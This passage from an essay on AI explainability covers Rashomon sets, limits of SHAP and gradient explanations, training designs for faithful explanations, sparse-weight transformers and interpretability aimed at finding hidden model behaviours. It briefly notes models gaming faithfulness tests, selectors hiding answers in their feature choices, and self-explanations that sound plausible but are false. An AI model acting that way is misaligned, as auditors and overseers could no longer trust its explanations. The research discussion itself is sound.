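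Rudin agrees that one good model is poor evidence about the world, so she uses Rashomon sets. In the interview, she describes sorting variables into those that matter in every good model, those that matter in none, and those that matter in some. For certain kinds of model, such as small decision trees, software can now list the entire set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) warns that averaging the good models into one may not help, since there may be many equally good averages. Rudin's laboratory instead resamples the data many times, finds many good models each time, and reports the whole distribution of each variable's importance. This is a multiverse analysis in which the models vary. For the two height columns, it would show that height matters in every good model, but that a model can use either column without the other.

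The result still depends on which kinds of model the analyst includes and how good a model has to be. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recommends searching the set of good models for one that meets further requirements, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. A lender could use the same search to find a model with a flattering explanation. To detect this, an auditor would need to know what the lender was searching for, preferably from a document written before the search.

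### How much a single explanation can reveal

Organisations that keep a complex model often explain its decisions one at a time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much the recipient learns from this. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that the model might be, as far as she knows. Once she learns the model's output for her case, only the functions that give that output remain, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once she also learns the explanation, only those that would have the same explanation remain, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

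$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{s_1 g(x_1) + s_2 g(x_2) + \dots + s_n g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

To compute it, we draw $n$ random cases $x_i$, assign each a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and find the function in the set that best matches the labels. We then average how well it matches them over many draws. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, a set that can match any labels scores 1, and a single function scores 0.

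If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the output and the gradient determine the whole function, so the complexity falls to 0 and the explanation is highly informative. But if she knows only that the model is differentiable, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the gradient is not informative. Any function that matches the random labels can be bent in a tiny region around her case until it has the required output and gradient. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the random cases, so the function matches the labels as well as before.

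Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP isn't informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant's case. The values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can match the random labels in tiny regions that exclude those cases, and still have any SHAP values that the original could have. The same holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature. Rudin recommends additive models as readable, and they are if people can see every feature's curve, but one applicant's SHAP values give only one point on each curve.

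Explanations become informative when the recipient knows more about the model. Gradients are informative if the slope and curvature have known limits, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough random cases. The provider can also add information to the explanation, for example by guaranteeing that within a distance $r$ of the applicant, the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. If the slope also has a known limit, this guarantee makes the gradient informative.

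The title is broader than the theorems, which cover particular methods and sets of functions and mostly assume continuous features. The general claim remains a conjecture. With a feature like job type, many of the random cases would share the applicant's value, so the proof for SHAP wouldn't work as it stands. "Not informative" also has a narrow meaning. A counterfactual that truthfully tells an applicant she would get the loan with an income of €30,000 is useful to her even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

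"Informative" is also a weaker term than it sounds, because an explanation only has to reduce the complexity by some amount, however small. Gradients qualify under any finite limits on slope and curvature, even very large ones, and a network with smooth activation functions always has such limits on a bounded range of inputs. A provider who sends a single SHAP plot or gradient should therefore also state the range over which it holds. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their current form, would satisfy the EU's right to an explanation.

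In a statistics blog post, Jessica Hullman (2023) reports a similar argument from a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who leads this research with Sebastian Bordt. An extended version of SHAP scores combinations of features, and it describes a model fully if it includes combinations as large as any the model uses. With 20 features, that can take more than a million scores, so the guarantee is most useful for simple models, which least need explaining.

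### Training a network to be explained

Madsen and colleagues criticize both approaches, arguing that researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them, and that people often call a network readable when only part of it is. For example, the attention layer in older translation networks computes a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. But the layers before it may already have mixed the words together, so a large weight at the position of "doctor" doesn't show that the word "doctor" mattered. Similarly, a modular network might answer a question by running modules called "find", "filter" and "find the largest number" in sequence. The sequence is readable, but each module is itself a network that may not do what its name suggests.

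They describe three designs that leave the network's architecture alone and change its training. Training with very few connections is a fourth option:

| Design | What changes | Choice it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable faithfulness | The network trains on inputs with parts missing | What to put in place of a deleted word | A search for the best explanation |
| Explanation first | The network receives only the features in the explanation | Which explanation to report afterwards | Any useful information left out |
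| Self-explanation | The network outputs an answer and its reasons | None so far | Convincing reasons that may be false |
| Sparse weights | Training sets most connections to zero | Part of the choice of circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

In the deletion test behind the comprehensiveness score, an ordinary network may react to the gaps in the text instead of the missing information. The first design fixes this by training the network on texts with random words masked. The test then becomes a fair measurement, and the analyst can search for the set of words that scores best. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2.

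The search takes a lot of computation, because there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 words out of 20, so in practice the analyst has to settle for a good set rather than the best one. The analyst also decides how many words to highlight. The design assumes that the provider trains the network honestly. A dishonest provider could train it to recognise the masked texts and answer them differently, as in the experiment that inflated scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

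In the explanation-first design, a selector program chooses features and the network predicts from those alone. This doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Early versions trained the two parts together, and the selector learned to encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, it might select the first word of every good review and the last word of every bad one, so that the network could predict the label from the word's position. The highlighted words would then not show why a review was classified as good or bad. Training the two parts separately prevents this, although the selector can still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

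Self-explanation is the most convenient design and has the least evidence behind it. Language models learn to explain themselves from explanations that people write or rate, but those people don't know how the model computes its answers, so the training rewards explanations that sound plausible. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make these explanations faithful, and later experiments on models' accounts of their own reasoning give little reason to think the problem has been solved.

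### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

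They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and removed as much of each model as they could while keeping the error on the task within a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Replacing everything outside a circuit with average activations preserved performance, while ablating the circuit severely reduced performance.

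The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. This explanation leads to the risky prediction that in a very long list the average should become too weak, and the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this error, but so did ordinary models of similar ability.

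That is good evidence for the explanation, but the researchers interpreted only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The diagram of the bracket circuit also omits some of the parts involved. Counting those, the circuit's parts have 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. A smaller circuit is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily the only one that would pass the same tests, and the researchers didn't count how many others would.

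*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and included ordinary models as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the ordinary models. The weights set to zero are trivially interpretable, as the paper notes, but counting them inflates the total. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable without being examined.

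Scale is the main obstacle for sparse models. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, so there is room for improvement. But Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce an interpretable frontier model. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger networks.

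They also trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example worked less well. A bridge brings back the problem of post-hoc interpretation, because the sparse model is an explanation of the ordinary one and may not match it.

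### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh defends post-hoc methods for scientific work, where people want to learn about the world and can check what they find. Scientists gain understanding from models they know are partly false, such as those that ignore friction. An approximate explanation of a network can help too, if the scientist says where it stops being reliable and tests what follows from it. Oh calls this "bounded factivity".

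His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in slices of pancreas. Researchers usually concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin, but attribution maps for the best network highlighted alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue. The maps also led Klein and colleagues to measure the distance from clusters of hormone-producing cells to fat cells. The clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass. This finding rests on the measured distances, so it would stand even if the maps had misrepresented the network.

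Oh argues, against Rudin, that a readable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a network, so anyone who accepts one simplification should accept the other. The comparison works for a scientist, who can correct either by experiment, but not for an applicant whom a model has refused. A readable model that is wrong about the world is still the true reason for her refusal, whereas a wrong explanation of a network misstates that reason. Oh limits the defence to scientific models that researchers can inspect, and acknowledges that the argument relies on one main case and gives no measurable standard for when an explanation is close enough.

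Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model can't reveal how the world produces the outcomes, because tests of faithfulness and reliability don't measure that. For example, an explanation can suggest how diabetes develops, but confirming it requires evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on the tissue. The suggestion is a hypothesis worth testing only if it has some support from existing theory or there is a way to test it.

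Their argument is about opaque models, but it applies equally to readable ones. Someone who reads the three rules for predicting arrests has a perfectly faithful account of the model but still doesn't know why people reoffend. Rudin similarly says that past crimes can predict future ones without causing them.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Engineers often don't need to know whether an explanation is the only correct one, as long as it helps them fix something. Nanda and colleagues have reorganised their work around this idea. They choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge methods by how well they perform on it. They start with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only if those fail.

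A team that has promised to find a hidden behaviour in a model has much less freedom to decide what counts as success, and can't count a beautiful diagram. The promise also makes it clear when the team has failed, whereas with many explanations of circuits or features, failure is hard to see.

One objection is that doing well on the task may not mean achieving the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the change, warns that the more people optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from what it represents. A method tuned to find behaviours that researchers planted might miss those that arise on their own. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to judging these tools by a chosen downstream metric.

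A method's usefulness can also mislead us about why it worked. Suppose auditors find the hidden behaviour in 40 of 100 models without explanations and in 60 with them, while another group, given explanations that belong to different models, finds it in 58. Then nearly all the benefit came from something other than the explanations' content, perhaps from looking longer or being reminded what to look for. The engineer may be happy with 60 either way, but she has no grounds for believing the explanations. Similarly, sparse autoencoders with largely random directions edited facts about as well as fully trained ones.

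Comparing a new method with a simple one, as Nanda and colleagues do, is valuable because it shows whether the new method is worth the extra effort. But only comparison with a null shows whether the content of the explanation caused the improvement. Hullman doubts that anyone would want to base a research programme on explanations that improve decisions regardless of what they mean.

Developers can also test a model's outputs without explaining them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, recommend that experts check and certify a system's predictions instead of giving users post-hoc explanations to win their trust. They would keep the study of a model's internals for technical analysis. Testing is more direct for a known risk, such as discrimination by sex, but testers have to know what to test for. Madsen and colleagues describe a hospital whose hiring system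 accepted only people with programming experience for a job entering patient data. No standard fairness test would have checked for that. An explanation that highlighted "programming" could have alerted the hospital to the problem even if it was only roughly faithful, and the hospital could then have confirmed it by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in that word.
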